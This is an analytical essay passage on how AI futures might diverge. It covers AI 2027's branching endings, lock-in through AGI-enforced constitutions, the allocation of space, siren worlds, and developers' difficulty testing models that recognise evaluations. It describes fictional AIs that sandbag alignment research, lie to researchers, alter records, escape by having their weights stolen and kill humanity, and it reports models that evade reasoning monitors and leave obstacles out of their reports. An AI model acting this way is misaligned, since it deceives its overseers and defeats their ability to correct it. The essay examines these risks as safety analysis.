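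Agent-4 plans to make the next AI loyal to itself, and it hides this by doing poor work on the small part of alignment research that might expose it. An older AI, Agent-3, notices that some copies of Agent-4 do better on alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to them, as if Agent-4 had been using its intelligence to fail. Other tools show Agent-4 thinking about deception at odd moments, but none of this is proof. A whistleblower gives a memo about the evidence to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, and the government joins the company's leaders on an Oversight Committee. Their Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is two months behind.

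The two versions are the same up to this point. The committee then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one version, and 6–4 to slow down in the other. The story attributes the decision to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears, although both are present before the versions separate. The table shows what changes next.

| | The committee continues | The committee slows down |
|---|---|---|
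| Agent-4's position | It keeps its job after quick fixes that remove the warning signs | It loses its shared memory, so its copies have to write to one another in English |
| What researchers learn | They cannot follow its work, and it gives them confusing explanations | They question isolated copies, whose lies contradict one another |
| The next AI | Agent-5, which Agent-4 builds to keep the world safe for Agent-4 | Safer-1, which is still misaligned but reasons in English that people can read |
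| Immediate cost | None that the committee can see | Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4 |

If the committee continues, Agent-5 wins trust by giving excellent advice, managing the economy well and mostly following the rules. By the end of 2027, people have probably lost their last chance to regain control, but they do not know it. Agent-5 and a misaligned Chinese AI then negotiate what looks like a peace treaty and design a joint successor that serves them both. For more than a year afterwards, people have cures for most diseases and a generous basic income, and they see no sign of treachery. The successor kills nearly everyone in 2030, when people have become an obstacle to its factories.

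The better ending depends on much more than the vote to slow down. Researchers have to turn the readable but misaligned Safer-1 into a trustworthy AI, and then keep each more powerful successor trustworthy. Some of the people in charge fantasise about taking over the world, but none of them can act on it. OpenBrain has to regain its lead, which it does after the president closes rival American projects and sells it most of their computing power. China considers war but doesn't start one. If each of these five steps had an 80% chance of going well, the vote would lead to the better ending only about a third of the time.

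The vote to continue is almost enough by itself to cause disaster, while the vote to slow down only keeps a good outcome possible. Kokotajlo and his co-authors acknowledge that the better ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. They describe it as muddling through with some luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles", and they do not recommend it as a plan.

### Whether the better ending is good

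*Our first project*, the AI Futures Project's post announcing the scenario, calls this ending "utopia (sort of)". Poverty disappears, cities become clean and safe, and people begin to settle the solar system. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think the long-run outcome would be very positive for most people compared with what they expected in 2025.

In the scenario, a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the superintelligence in 2028, and the public knows little about it. When the government releases a version of the AI to everyone, it secretly instructs the AI to make people feel better about AI. People get a superintelligent adviser on their phones that tries to answer honestly, "except on certain topics". A superintelligent surveillance system mostly targets real crime. The AI also gives a misaligned Chinese AI a share of the resources in space, in a deal that the White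 House knows about but the public does not.

The government still has to decide who owns the rest of space and what rights digital minds should have. If it got those rights wrong, most citizens would notice no difference in their own lives.

An appendix to *AI 2027* describes another point at which the outcome could go either way. It argues that the committee cannot hold all the real power and leave democracy alone forever, because people would eventually realise how much power it had. The committee might share control with Congress and finally with the public, or it might use the AI to undermine democracy, perhaps while keeping elections for show. If it undermined democracy, it could probably hold on to power indefinitely. Kokotajlo and his co-authors find both outcomes plausible. They think the members would most likely have decided among themselves in 2028 which to pursue, and that in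 2030 outsiders might still be unable to tell what they had decided.

These two futures are a better example of a good outcome close to a subtly bad one than the two sides of the 6–4 vote. They have the same technology and wealth, and for a time they look the same. Extinction isn't possible in either. People can still correct their mistakes about digital minds if the committee gives up its power. If it keeps that power, the future depends on the values of a few people and could fall far short or even be outright bad.

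AI character could determine which of the two happens. The committee changes the AI's rules so that it will not help with unapproved attempts to alter future AIs' goals, and every member can read the records of what the others ask it. These measures protect members from one another but do much less to protect the public, because the AI gives the highest priority to orders that the whole committee has approved. An AI with these rules would resist a lone plotter but might help a united committee end democracy. A further rule against helping anyone end democracy might change the result, as in the case of the general.

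### The same decision with stronger rivals

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post objected that both endings assume a world with only one or two leading AIs. A follow-up scenario, which members of the same team helped to shape, instead puts two American competitors only a month behind OpenBrain. In this scenario, Agent-4 prepares to resist before anyone tries to shut it down.

One competitor, Elaris Labs, has an AI called Elara-3 that turns out to be aligned. The president orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against people, but Agent-4 has altered its records and casts doubt on Elara-3, so the human experts get an ambiguous result. The government shuts Agent-4 down anyway, which saves humanity in the original story.

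By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and has formed an alliance with the leading Chinese AI. It publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that any government with enough computers can run it. More than a dozen countries run it because they fear American dominance. After a drone attack on a data centre and threats of nuclear war, the AIs reach a settlement. The Chinese AI receives half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 manages the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies.

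People in this future reach "grand heights", but they permanently lose three-quarters of the resources they could have used, and someone living on Earth would have no reason to notice. How bad the loss is depends on one's moral view. If value is proportional to resources and the other AIs produce nothing worthwhile, the future can have at most a quarter of the value it might have had, so it cannot be mostly great. But if value has an upper limit, and a quarter of the resources is enough to get close to it, almost no value is lost.

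The follow-up weakens the idea that everything depends on one committee. The decision to shut down Agent-4 was correct but came too late to prevent most of the loss, because Agent-4 had already escaped. Elara-3's character mattered more than that decision. Its predecessor was honest about its own behaviour, so developers could see when its alignment began to drift and correct it. They then passed this honesty on to Elara-3. This illustrates Christiano's basin of attraction, though the scenario comes with a warning that other goals could overpower honesty during training.

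The writer was also surprised that the ending was so similar to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, with a division of space and a new AI to enforce it. Two earlier attempts at a different ending had run into problems. The writer isn't sure whether different paths tend to lead to a similar bargain or whether the endings are similar only because the writer borrowed the enforcing AI from the original.

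### Five more forks

*The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), makes a wider comparison across five scenarios. They vary in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one group or many control the most advanced systems. The table shows where each scenario divides.

| Scenario | What differs at the fork | One ending | The other ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Whether a huge training run succeeds | It disappoints, and AI becomes a modest tool that most people can use | It succeeds, and criminals exploit an open model that follows |
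| Big AI | How the United States restricts open models | It limits their release, and Europe builds a competitive alternative | It also claims authority over training abroad, and five American companies dominate |
| Diplomacy | Whether researchers learn to read AIs' inner workings | They do, and a treaty licenses advanced AI | They do not, and a fragile pause gives way to rivalry |
| Arms race | How China acts against Taiwan | It invades, and a largely automated war begins | It imposes a blockade, and a nuclear standoff ends in an uneasy truce |
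| Take-off | Whether the AIs that run the world share human aims | They mostly do, and people live in abundance | They do not, and they seize control |

Only some of these forks depend on a choice that someone could have made differently. The Big AI scenario is the clearest example of a small difference leading to different endings. Both endings restrict open models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the legal reach of the restriction differs. In the Plateau scenario, nobody chooses whether the training run works, and the better ending follows if it fails, because society gets more time to adapt.

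The two endings of Take-off look the same until about 2030, but in the bad one most of the AIs were never aligned and had been waiting to take over until they controlled enough of the economy and the armed forces. The endings may not be close in their causes, because preventing the takeover would have required different AIs from the start, and the story doesn't show how large a change in training that would have taken.

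Several of the better endings are also mixed. In the treaty ending of Diplomacy, which CFG calls "Licensed utopia", the world economy grows by 7% a year and health improves greatly, but many people worry about the power of the few licensed companies. In the good ending of Take-off, AIs consult people regularly but no longer act only in people's interest. Many have developed a drive to solve mathematical problems, and this work sometimes uses resources that people need.

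That ending finishes with a decision to slow down and think about what kind of future is worth pursuing before making any path permanent. This may protect against a subtle mistake less well than it seems to, because the same AIs have been managing public debate, and entertainment from the AIs' makers has drawn people's attention away from politics. If the AIs' own interests influenced the discussion they organised, people might choose a flawed future after what felt to them like careful reflection.

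### What a forked story can show

Anyone writing a detailed story has to say how one event leads to another. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think this gave them a much better understanding of the situation than abstract claims that a superior intelligence would find some way to win. The detail also lets readers question particular steps, such as whether taking away Agent-4's shared memory would really have exposed its lies, or whether Agent-4 would have prepared for that. A story that survives such questions describes a possible mechanism, and a company could use it to decide which safeguards to build.

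*AI 2027* can't show that only a small difference separates good and bad outcomes in reality, because its writers chose how close to make the committee's vote. They could have written a 9–1 vote in each ending and changed almost nothing that follows. The close vote only makes the endings feel nearer to each other.

Stories also make each choice look more decisive than it probably is. In *AI 2027*, a takeover happens if the committee votes to continue and is avoided if it votes to slow down. Suppose the true chance of a takeover were 70% after continuing and 50% after slowing down. The vote would still matter enormously, since it would change the risk by 20 percentage points, but the outcome would usually be the same either way.

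Estimating such chances would require many versions of the story with different starting assumptions. Kokotajlo and his co-authors explored many other branches and ran tabletop exercises, in which people act out the roles. CFG chose its scenarios partly to be diverse and thought-provoking, so they are useful for testing policies but are a poor sample of likely futures. Even a large set of exercises would partly reflect what the players already believed about AI. Researchers would learn more, at least about AIs no more capable than the ones tested, by giving AIs slightly different characters, running them through the same simulated crises many times and recording how often the outcome changed.

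## The late stage: decisions that may become permanent

The committee in *AI 2027* could keep power indefinitely because it no longer needed soldiers and officials who might refuse its orders. Such refusals, along with death, invention and war, have eventually undone almost every arrangement that people meant to be permanent. In his Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove these sources of change. A modest difference between two societies might then last because it existed when change stopped.

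### An AGI-enforced constitution

MacAskill's main example comes from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which argues that AGI would make it possible to preserve a set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. If the paper is right, a government that dominated the world could use AGI to make its constitution last that long.

It begins by aligning an AGI with the constitution. No text covers every case, and the founders can't explain what they meant after they die, but while alive they could discuss hard cases with the AGI until it could predict their judgements about new ones. Finnveden and his co-authors think this is easier than alignment in general, because the enforcer only has to be about as capable as a person. A dominant government could also ban rival AIs, which would give it time for slow and expensive checks that a company in a race could not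 carry out. They expect misaligned AIs to end up in charge if people never solve even this easier problem.

The government then gives the AGI power. The AGI might run the country itself, or every military and police robot might obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI. Many coups have depended on soldiers who joined in or stood aside, and these robots would do neither. The AGI could also afford to watch everyone. If watching one person took roughly as much computing power as a human brain, renting it in 2022 would have cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so ten years later the cost would be between about $300 and $15,000 a year. Finnveden and his co-authors think that much less surveillance would probably be enough, since the government would mainly have to stop people from building weapons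 of mass destruction or leaving for parts of space it did not control.

Next, it stores copies of the AGI in many places. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of flipping between checks, and a repair program then sets every copy to the majority value. With three copies, the program chooses the wrong value about three times in 10,000. With eleven, it does so about four times in 10 billion. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is why the copies should be far apart. Extra copies do not protect against a flaw in the original.

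The AGIs that carry out the constitution have to keep learning, which might change their values. So the government reloads the original AGI from time to time and asks it to judge its successors. After ten thousand years, the original would need a long briefing, which might change its views too. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest waking several copies, giving each the facts in a different order, and treating any disagreement among them as a warning. A very cautious government could forbid the arguments that caused trouble, or stop work on philosophy and technology altogether.

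MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what the US Constitution means. Madison owned slaves, so the comparison also shows what could go wrong. Two countries could adopt identical constitutions that protect "every person", but the founders of one might tell their AGI that "person" includes digital minds, while the founders of the other tell theirs that it means only humans. The AGIs would then enforce opposite rules about digital minds for as long as they lasted.

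An AGI could preserve a procedure for amendments just as well. Finnveden and his co-authors think it might be good to build institutions that resist all change except through a few processes that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. Voters could then correct a mistake about digital minds if enough of them wanted to.

The three writers are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because complete stagnation would be enough. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, but they are less sure that they have found every way an AI's values could drift. They don't claim that anyone will try to create such a society.

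### Removing the usual sources of change

Rulers die, and their successors often want something different. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. It's unclear how much change the deaths of rulers have caused. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But it also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Most dictators must lose power in other ways, so longer life would matter mainly if combined with other mechanisms for keeping power.

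Change also comes from children who disagree with their parents. The physicist Max Planck thought science usually advances because older scientists die and people with better views replace them. Moral progress may work the same way, but a society that designed its new minds could choose their values. A dictator's subjects would then sincerely approve of the regime, and nobody would need to spy on them. A democracy could have a similar problem if it gave every new mind the moral views of the day, including the view that owning digital minds is acceptable.

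Adults also change their minds, and self-modification could prevent this. A believer might make their faith immune to evidence, perhaps under pressure from neighbours to prove their loyalty. A person who made themselves want to obey a religious teacher, and keep wanting to, would have no motive to undo the change.

New technology has often changed both people's values and who holds power. Farming favoured hierarchies, and printing helped to spread Protestantism. At technological maturity, when a civilisation has discovered essentially everything it can, no invention remains that could unseat the people in charge. Better forecasting would already have let them avoid many of the mistakes that brought down earlier rulers.

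A single world power would have no rivals whose success or strength might make it change course. Caplan thinks members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith partly because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns, but its government wanted them again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

If several powers survived, a lasting advantage for defenders could still end conquest. Castles and trenches protected defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. At technological maturity, attackers might have no new ways left to find, so the division of territory at that point could last.

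### Lock-in escape velocity

These technologies need not exist when the decisive event happens. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can secure their power for only ten years. They use that time to make it very likely that they will stay in power for another 20, use those 20 years to prepare for another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Ten such periods add up to 10,230 years. A government with a 10% chance of losing power in each period has a 35% chance of lasting that long, and a 12% chance of lasting 20 periods, or about ten million years. If its leaders halve the risk each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, their chance of never losing power is about 81%. But if they cannot reduce the risk below 1% a year, they have only an even chance of surviving the first three periods, which add up to 70 years. The argument therefore works only if rulers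 keep making their position safer as they plan further ahead.

A government might entrench itself without a grand plan. Rapid progress in AI could bring home-made bioweapons or dangerously persuasive ideologies, and the surveillance that protected people from these would also protect the government. Each extension of that surveillance would be easy to justify, because someone who fears a fascist takeover may think it reckless to leave the future open. Finnveden and his co-authors add that a group could secure its position first and then take hundreds of years to decide which values to preserve.

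MacAskill thinks escape velocity may already be possible. If the United States develops superintelligence first and AGIs enforce a world order based on its liberal ideas, the country's founders will have shaped the long-run future through the Constitution they wrote in 1787. People living through such a point of no return might mistake it for an ordinary political settlement.

### Dividing the stars

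MacAskill's essay also considers how people might allocate star systems, whether by first claim, by auction or by a more principled procedure such as equal shares. The allocation could happen soon after an AI-driven industrial boom, because he estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

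Suppose three blocs agree that every star system will have an owner, that owners may trade, and that nobody may take a system by force. They still have to choose the first owners. Allocating systems by first claim would favor the bloc with the most launch capacity, an auction would favor the richest, and equal shares per person would favor the most populous.

| Rule | Bloc A | Bloc B | Bloc C |
|---|---|---|---|
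| First claim | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Auction | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Equal shares per person | 10% | 20% | 70% |

If attackers could easily capture star systems, later wars might soon make these shares irrelevant. If defenders can always hold what they have, one clause in the treaty could determine whether Bloc C has 5% or 70% of the systems a billion years later.

A first-claim rule could divide space even more unevenly than the table suggests. If two blocs send equally fast ships in every direction, the bloc that launches a week earlier reaches every system first. But a small difference in speed can outweigh a much longer head start. Suppose Bloc A launches a year early at 90% of the speed of light, and Bloc B's ships travel at 91%. Bloc B's ships overtake Bloc A's about 82 light-years from Earth. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so Bloc B claims nearly all of it.

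Giving everyone an equal share of the stars requires deciding who counts as a person. If digital minds count, a bloc could make a billion copies of them just before the allocation to get more shares. If they don't, most minds might own nothing for as long as the arrangement lasts. People might also sell their shares immediately to the highest bidder, and then the stars would have much the same owners as after an auction, although the sellers would have the money. *Splitting the sun equally* proposes letting people assign their shares directly to projects they support.

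Trade makes some of these differences less important. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, a minority with 1% of every galaxy could trade for nearly all the distant ones if the majority did not value them. Equal shares would give people with unusual values something to trade, but they might have nothing to offer if resources went to whoever claimed them first.

*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* suggests allocating only the nearest 1,000 light-years now and more distant shells in later stages. The first allocation would cover far less than a thousandth of the galaxy's stars, so a mistake in it would do little direct harm. But the winners of that allocation might gain enough power to dictate the later ones. The same discussion also raises the worry that the rich would buy favourable laws, so that only a "tiny basin of attraction" leads to lasting equality.

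All of this matters less if defence is difficult. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that defenders would have the advantage in a war between galaxies. An invasion fleet must carry fuel from home to slow down on arrival. If braking takes nine tonnes of fuel for every tonne of ship, the attacker has to launch ten tonnes to deliver one. The exhaust would also point at the defenders and reveal the fleet for thousands of years. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique, finds major errors in Millidge's physics and notes that some kinds of sail could slow a ship without fuel. It still considers his conclusion probably right, but objects that his argument is circular because it assumes two equally strong civilisations.

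This argument also doesn't fully fit MacAskill's example because neighbouring stars are a few light-years apart, while neighbouring galaxies are millions of light-years apart, so a star system would get much less warning of an attack. In today's military uses of space, attackers may even have the advantage, as Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space*.

The outcome might also be decided before any resources are allocated. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* expects that whoever first starts to surround the Sun with solar collectors will probably gain a decisive advantage, unless AGI has already given someone one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how the first project to build AGI might seize the resources of space and keep everyone else out, leaving the other blocs with only what the leader chose to give them.

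### How much might be settled this century

MacAskill personally estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. He bases this partly on his judgement, in his summary for Forethought, that there is more than a one-in-three chance of an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself) starting within ten years. He also expects that people who gain the power to preserve their values will use it, since people have often tried to do so with much weaker tools. In 1209, for example, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 their religion had disappeared from Europe.

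A one-third fall in variance would reduce the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, by only about 18%, so most of the uncertainty would remain. The same fall could reflect a one-in-three chance that this century settles everything, or certainty that it will settle a few important features and leave the rest open.

Some people who expect AI to transform the world are less sure that anything will become permanent. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but he treats lock-in as a weak point in his argument. In his Cold Takes post *Weak point in most important century lock-in*, he considers a version of the argument without lock-in, in which digital people or misaligned AIs come to run the world but billions of years of unpredictable developments still follow.

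### Ways in which lock-in could fail

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson criticised an earlier version of the argument, from MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson argued that immortality doesn't produce stable values. He wrote that firms, cities and nations can last a very long time, yet their values often change greatly, and that software "consistently rots" even though it doesn't age.

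Software mostly stops working well because the machines, other programs and users around it change. Copying errors are a poor explanation for this rot, because error correction can make them extremely rare. A constitution could also stop working well as the world around it changes, even if every copy were perfect. After a thousand years of designed minds, a rule about parents or nations might have no clear meaning. The original AGI could decide each new case, but its decisions would add up to a body of law that the founders had never considered. Firms and nations are a weaker comparison, since they change partly because new people replace the old ones, and an AGI-enforced constitution is supposed to prevent that.

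The enforcers might also turn against one another. Each copy of Stalin would want power for himself, so a government made up of them could be very unstable. Finnveden and his co-authors recognise this problem with copies of human minds and expect newly designed AGIs to be easier to control. They are also unsure about computer security, because one attack might cause worldwide damage if power were highly centralised.

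If an AGI enforced a treaty, each side would also have a reason to hide a loophole in the AGI. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes a 2015 contest to write harmless-looking code with a hidden fault. Entrants wrote a program for two countries to use to check that objects submitted for disarmament were real nuclear warheads. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material, so a country could have taken credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. MacAskill hopes that people will learn to read an AGI's inner workings well enough to rule out such tricks.

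Hanson's other main objection is outside competition. Many immortal beings could go on competing, so immortality doesn't lead to a single ruler. He thinks only a very sudden leap in one AI's abilities could produce such a ruler, and he doubts this will happen. In a later essay, MacAskill partly answers him by arguing that strong defences could also preserve a world divided among several powers. If defences were weak, immortal institutions with conflicting values might keep fighting, and natural selection would determine which of them survived.

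According to Hanson, even a world government would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and his co-authors accept that aliens could upset an otherwise stable order. A billion years would be only a thousandth of a trillion-year future, so such an encounter could leave most of that future open. But a billion years of people owning digital minds would still be an enormous loss.

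In his 2022 book, MacAskill favours institutions strong enough to limit competition while people work out what they value. Hanson replied that a central power able to do this could itself cause lock-in, and probably much sooner than competition would.

### Whether anyone will choose

Assadi's paper shows why it would be hard to do without some power of this kind. In what he calls an "evolutionary future", competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks agriculture arose this way. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over it. Similarly, digital minds competing for work might lose the capacity for conscious experience if it did not help them do their jobs. In space, groups that used all their resources to spread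 might displace groups that wanted to use some for anything else.

Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent this. A world government could ban practices that win competitions but make the world worse. Strong coordination between states could do the same. Or defence could be so easy that a group could safely ignore its rivals, as hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands could before farmers had ships that could reach them. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least

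P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who puts these at 60%, 50% and 50% should therefore give an evolutionary future a probability of at least 15%, leaving aside extinction and AI takeover. The probability could be higher because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. Assadi gives no numbers himself. He argues only that dismissing the possibility of an evolutionary future requires great confidence that at least one of the conditions will hold.

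Early differences may matter little in an evolutionary future. If competition rewards the same traits everywhere, a society that protects digital minds and one that owns them could both end up with whatever kind of mind works and spreads best. So a small choice is most likely to have permanent effects if one of Assadi's conditions holds. But the same conditions could make a mistake permanent. Assadi warns that moving towards a world government increases the risk of global tyranny, and he quotes Caplan's point that such a regime could stagnate without falling behind anyone. A government strong enough to prevent competition from costing digital minds their consciousness would also be strong enough to keep them as property.

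## Why a subtly bad future may look like a good one

A government strong enough to keep digital minds as property could also free them, but only if someone with influence saw a reason to. The fourth premise is that people may notice a bad course too late to correct it. An AI or an institution might have made the signs people rely on look good. People's standards might have shifted with their circumstances. Or the harm might fall on beings who have no way to complain.

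### Choosing the future that looks best

Suppose people ask a superintelligence to design possible futures, and people then choose the one they like most. In 2014 the researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined that such an AI was secretly malicious, but so well restricted that it could do harm only through the designs it offered. It would look for designs that passed every check people thought to make, and put as much suffering as possible where they would not look. Armstrong called these designs "siren worlds". A whole future is far more complicated than any inspection of it, so the AI would have plenty of room to hide things. People might even feel they were making moral progress during the inspection, if each doubt led to a satisfying answer that seemed to teach them something about their own values.

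Even without the malicious AI, a wide enough search will find some siren worlds by accident if they are possible, and people who pick the most attractive result may pick one. Armstrong also described "marketing worlds", where everything serves to make a good impression but no horror is deliberately hidden. For example, an inspector might compare two worlds by asking their inhabitants how happy they are. In one, people are happy and busy with their lives, so a few give irritable answers. The other contains puppets that feel nothing and always give the best possible answer. A cleverer questionnaire would not help if the puppets' maker could adjust them to suit it.

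Searching longer for a good future can make people more likely to choose a subtly bad one. Suppose one possible future in a million is excellent, and one in a billion is subtly bad but looks better than any excellent one. If people examine futures at random and choose the one that looks best, they will probably choose an excellent future after examining ten million, but a subtly bad one after examining ten billion.

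| Futures examined | Chance of choosing an excellent future | Chance of choosing a fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 99% | 1% |
| 1 billion | 37% | 63% |
| 10 billion | 0.005% | over 99.99% |

Considering more possible futures helps at first, because excellent ones are rare and a wider search is more likely to find one. It does harm once the search is likely to include a bad future that looks excellent. Rare, extreme errors in an AI's goal have the same effect. Here, though, the error is in people's own judgement, so asking them whether they are satisfied with their choice would not reveal it.

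Armstrong suggested searching less, for instance by taking the first future that seems good enough. People could also compare only the futures that follow from decisions they actually face. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to about 34 million futures, and at the rates in the table, there is about a 3% chance that at least one is a fake. This works only if none of the decisions would give control to an AI that aims to win approval.

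The conclusion depends on these rates, which are invented. Faking the happiness of a whole civilisation might take more resources than making it happy, in which case fakes would be extremely rare. The conclusion also depends on fakes looking better than the real thing. If they only looked equally good, excellent futures would outnumber them a thousand to one among the top candidates, and a longer search would do no harm. Armstrong expects fakes to look better because a good world has to put some of its effort into being good, whereas a fake can put all of it into appearance. That is plausible if a world is judged by one inspection, but less clear if people live in it for centuries.

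### AIs that recognise a test

Developers face a small version of this problem when they decide whether an AI is safe to use. They put it in invented situations, such as one where it could sabotage a project, and watch what it does. If the AI can tell that the situation is invented, good behaviour may show only how it acts when someone is watching.

By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model, often understood that researchers were testing it and told them it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening, as Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’*. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the later Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that such awareness might weaken Anthropic's evidence that the model was well aligned.

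OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on two models released in November, records more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Yet its scores on most alignment tests were about the same. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the similar scores a step backward, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. He thinks it safe to assume that later versions of Astra will always detect when they are being tested, unless OpenAI changes course. Two models are limited evidence for such a firm prediction, though the direction is clear enough.

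A good test result is less informative if the model recognised the test. Recognition doesn't prove bad intent, since an honest model could notice the test and behave as it always does. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would do serious harm if nobody were watching, and that a test exposes 90% of such models and passes every harmless one. A pass then lowers the chance that the model is harmful to about 1%. If harmful models recognise four tests in five and behave well in those, the test exposes only 18% of them. The developer sees the same pass, but it lowers the chance from 10% to just over 8%.

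GPT-6.2 Astra was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports on what it had done. A manager who reads that a task is finished, but not that a missing file prevented part of it, will wrongly think the work is complete. Training that rewards convincing reports might be enough to cause such omissions, even if the model has no secret plan.

METR's most recent review of Anthropic shows how much doubt these limits leave. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that the company's models pose a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and that some harmful behaviour may appear only in particular situations and be hard to find. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's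 best guess that Anthropic is right about the low risk, but they base this mainly on what the models cannot yet do, and much less on alignment training or safeguards. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

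If the models are safe mostly because they are not capable enough to do great harm, each improvement in capability weakens that reassurance, and tests would have to take its place. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are still no settled methods for such tests. She finds it hard to tell whether companies' training has improved their models or just taught them to do well on alignment tests. OpenAI notes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

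This shows that developers already have trouble telling good behaviour from behaviour that looks good in a test, but not that current AIs are hiding a bad future from anyone. The difficulty would matter far more if people came to depend on AIs to know how society was doing.

### Contentment by design

People can also misjudge their world even when nobody deceives them. Those with few choices often learn to want what they can get, and philosophers call these wants "adaptive preferences". A society that designed its new minds could produce such preferences deliberately and much more reliably.

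Imagine a settlement whose founders design every inhabitant to be satisfied with its customs, whatever they are. The inhabitants work sixteen hours a day building monuments that nobody visits. They can read about other ways of life and complain without punishment, but when asked, 99% sincerely say they would change nothing. The same share would say so if the founders had instead chosen a four-hour day spent on music and friendship.

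The inhabitants could not have come to object, so their approval gives a visitor no reason to think the customs are good. Approval in a free society does give some reason. Suppose most people there would come to approve of 90% of good arrangements and 30% of bad ones. A visitor who initially thought good and bad equally likely should then be 75% confident that an approved arrangement is good. In the settlement, approval is equally likely whether the customs are good or bad, so the visitor's confidence stays at 50%.

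It doesn't follow that the settlement is bad. A hedonist could still value the inhabitants' happiness, but would be relying on how they feel, not on what they think of the monuments.

Another objection is that nobody chooses their own starting point. Evolution gave humans a liking for sweet food and company, and parents teach their children what to admire. If an outside origin made approval worthless, everyone's approval would be worthless. But the settlers' approval is poor evidence because their satisfaction doesn't respond to how they live. A child from a loving home also has tastes that someone else shaped, yet will usually notice being cheated or overworked. People's approval is good evidence to the extent that they would have withheld it if things had been worse, knew enough to tell the difference, and could have objected without much risk.

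A designed mind might meet this standard for some features of its life and fail it for others. If the settlers could still complain about hunger and broken tools, their silence on those subjects would be some evidence that nothing was wrong, but their views on the length of the working day would not show whether the hours were acceptable. Real cases would probably be mixed like this, with people arguing about taxes but never about whether one person may own another.

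### Those whom nobody asks

Accurate information and independent judgement are still not enough if only some of the beings affected have them. Surveys and elections record only the opinions of those who take part. Suppose a world has 10 billion citizens, 95% of whom are content, and 10 trillion digital minds, half of whom are suffering. The official figure for contentment would be 95%, which is accurate for citizens, but including the digital minds would lower it to about 50%.

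Factory farming already works in much this way. Animals don't answer surveys and are counted as products in economic figures, so it can continue without anyone faking a statistic or altering people's values. Most of the relevant facts are public.

The facts themselves would be harder to obtain for digital minds. Owners would probably train them to be pleasant to customers, and a mind that has learned to say it is content may say so whatever it feels. Complaints could also mislead, because a program with no experiences might produce moving ones. So even a well-meaning government that asked digital minds how they were would not know whether to believe the answers. It would need other evidence about which programs can suffer and from what, and owners would have a financial interest in disputing that evidence.

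### Decline without a decisive moment

*What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by Christiano, describes how people might drift into a flawed future. Christiano thinks an AI catastrophe probably won't match the usual picture, in which a malicious system takes its makers by surprise. In the first of his two stories, machine learning makes society much better at getting whatever it can measure, and this slowly goes wrong.

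AI systems learn by trial and error, so they improve fastest at goals whose results are quick and easy to measure. It is easier to train an AI to persuade someone to vote for a candidate than to help them work out whether the candidate would bring about the society they want. Christiano's other examples include reducing reported crimes versus preventing crime, and raising the satisfaction people report versus giving them good lives.

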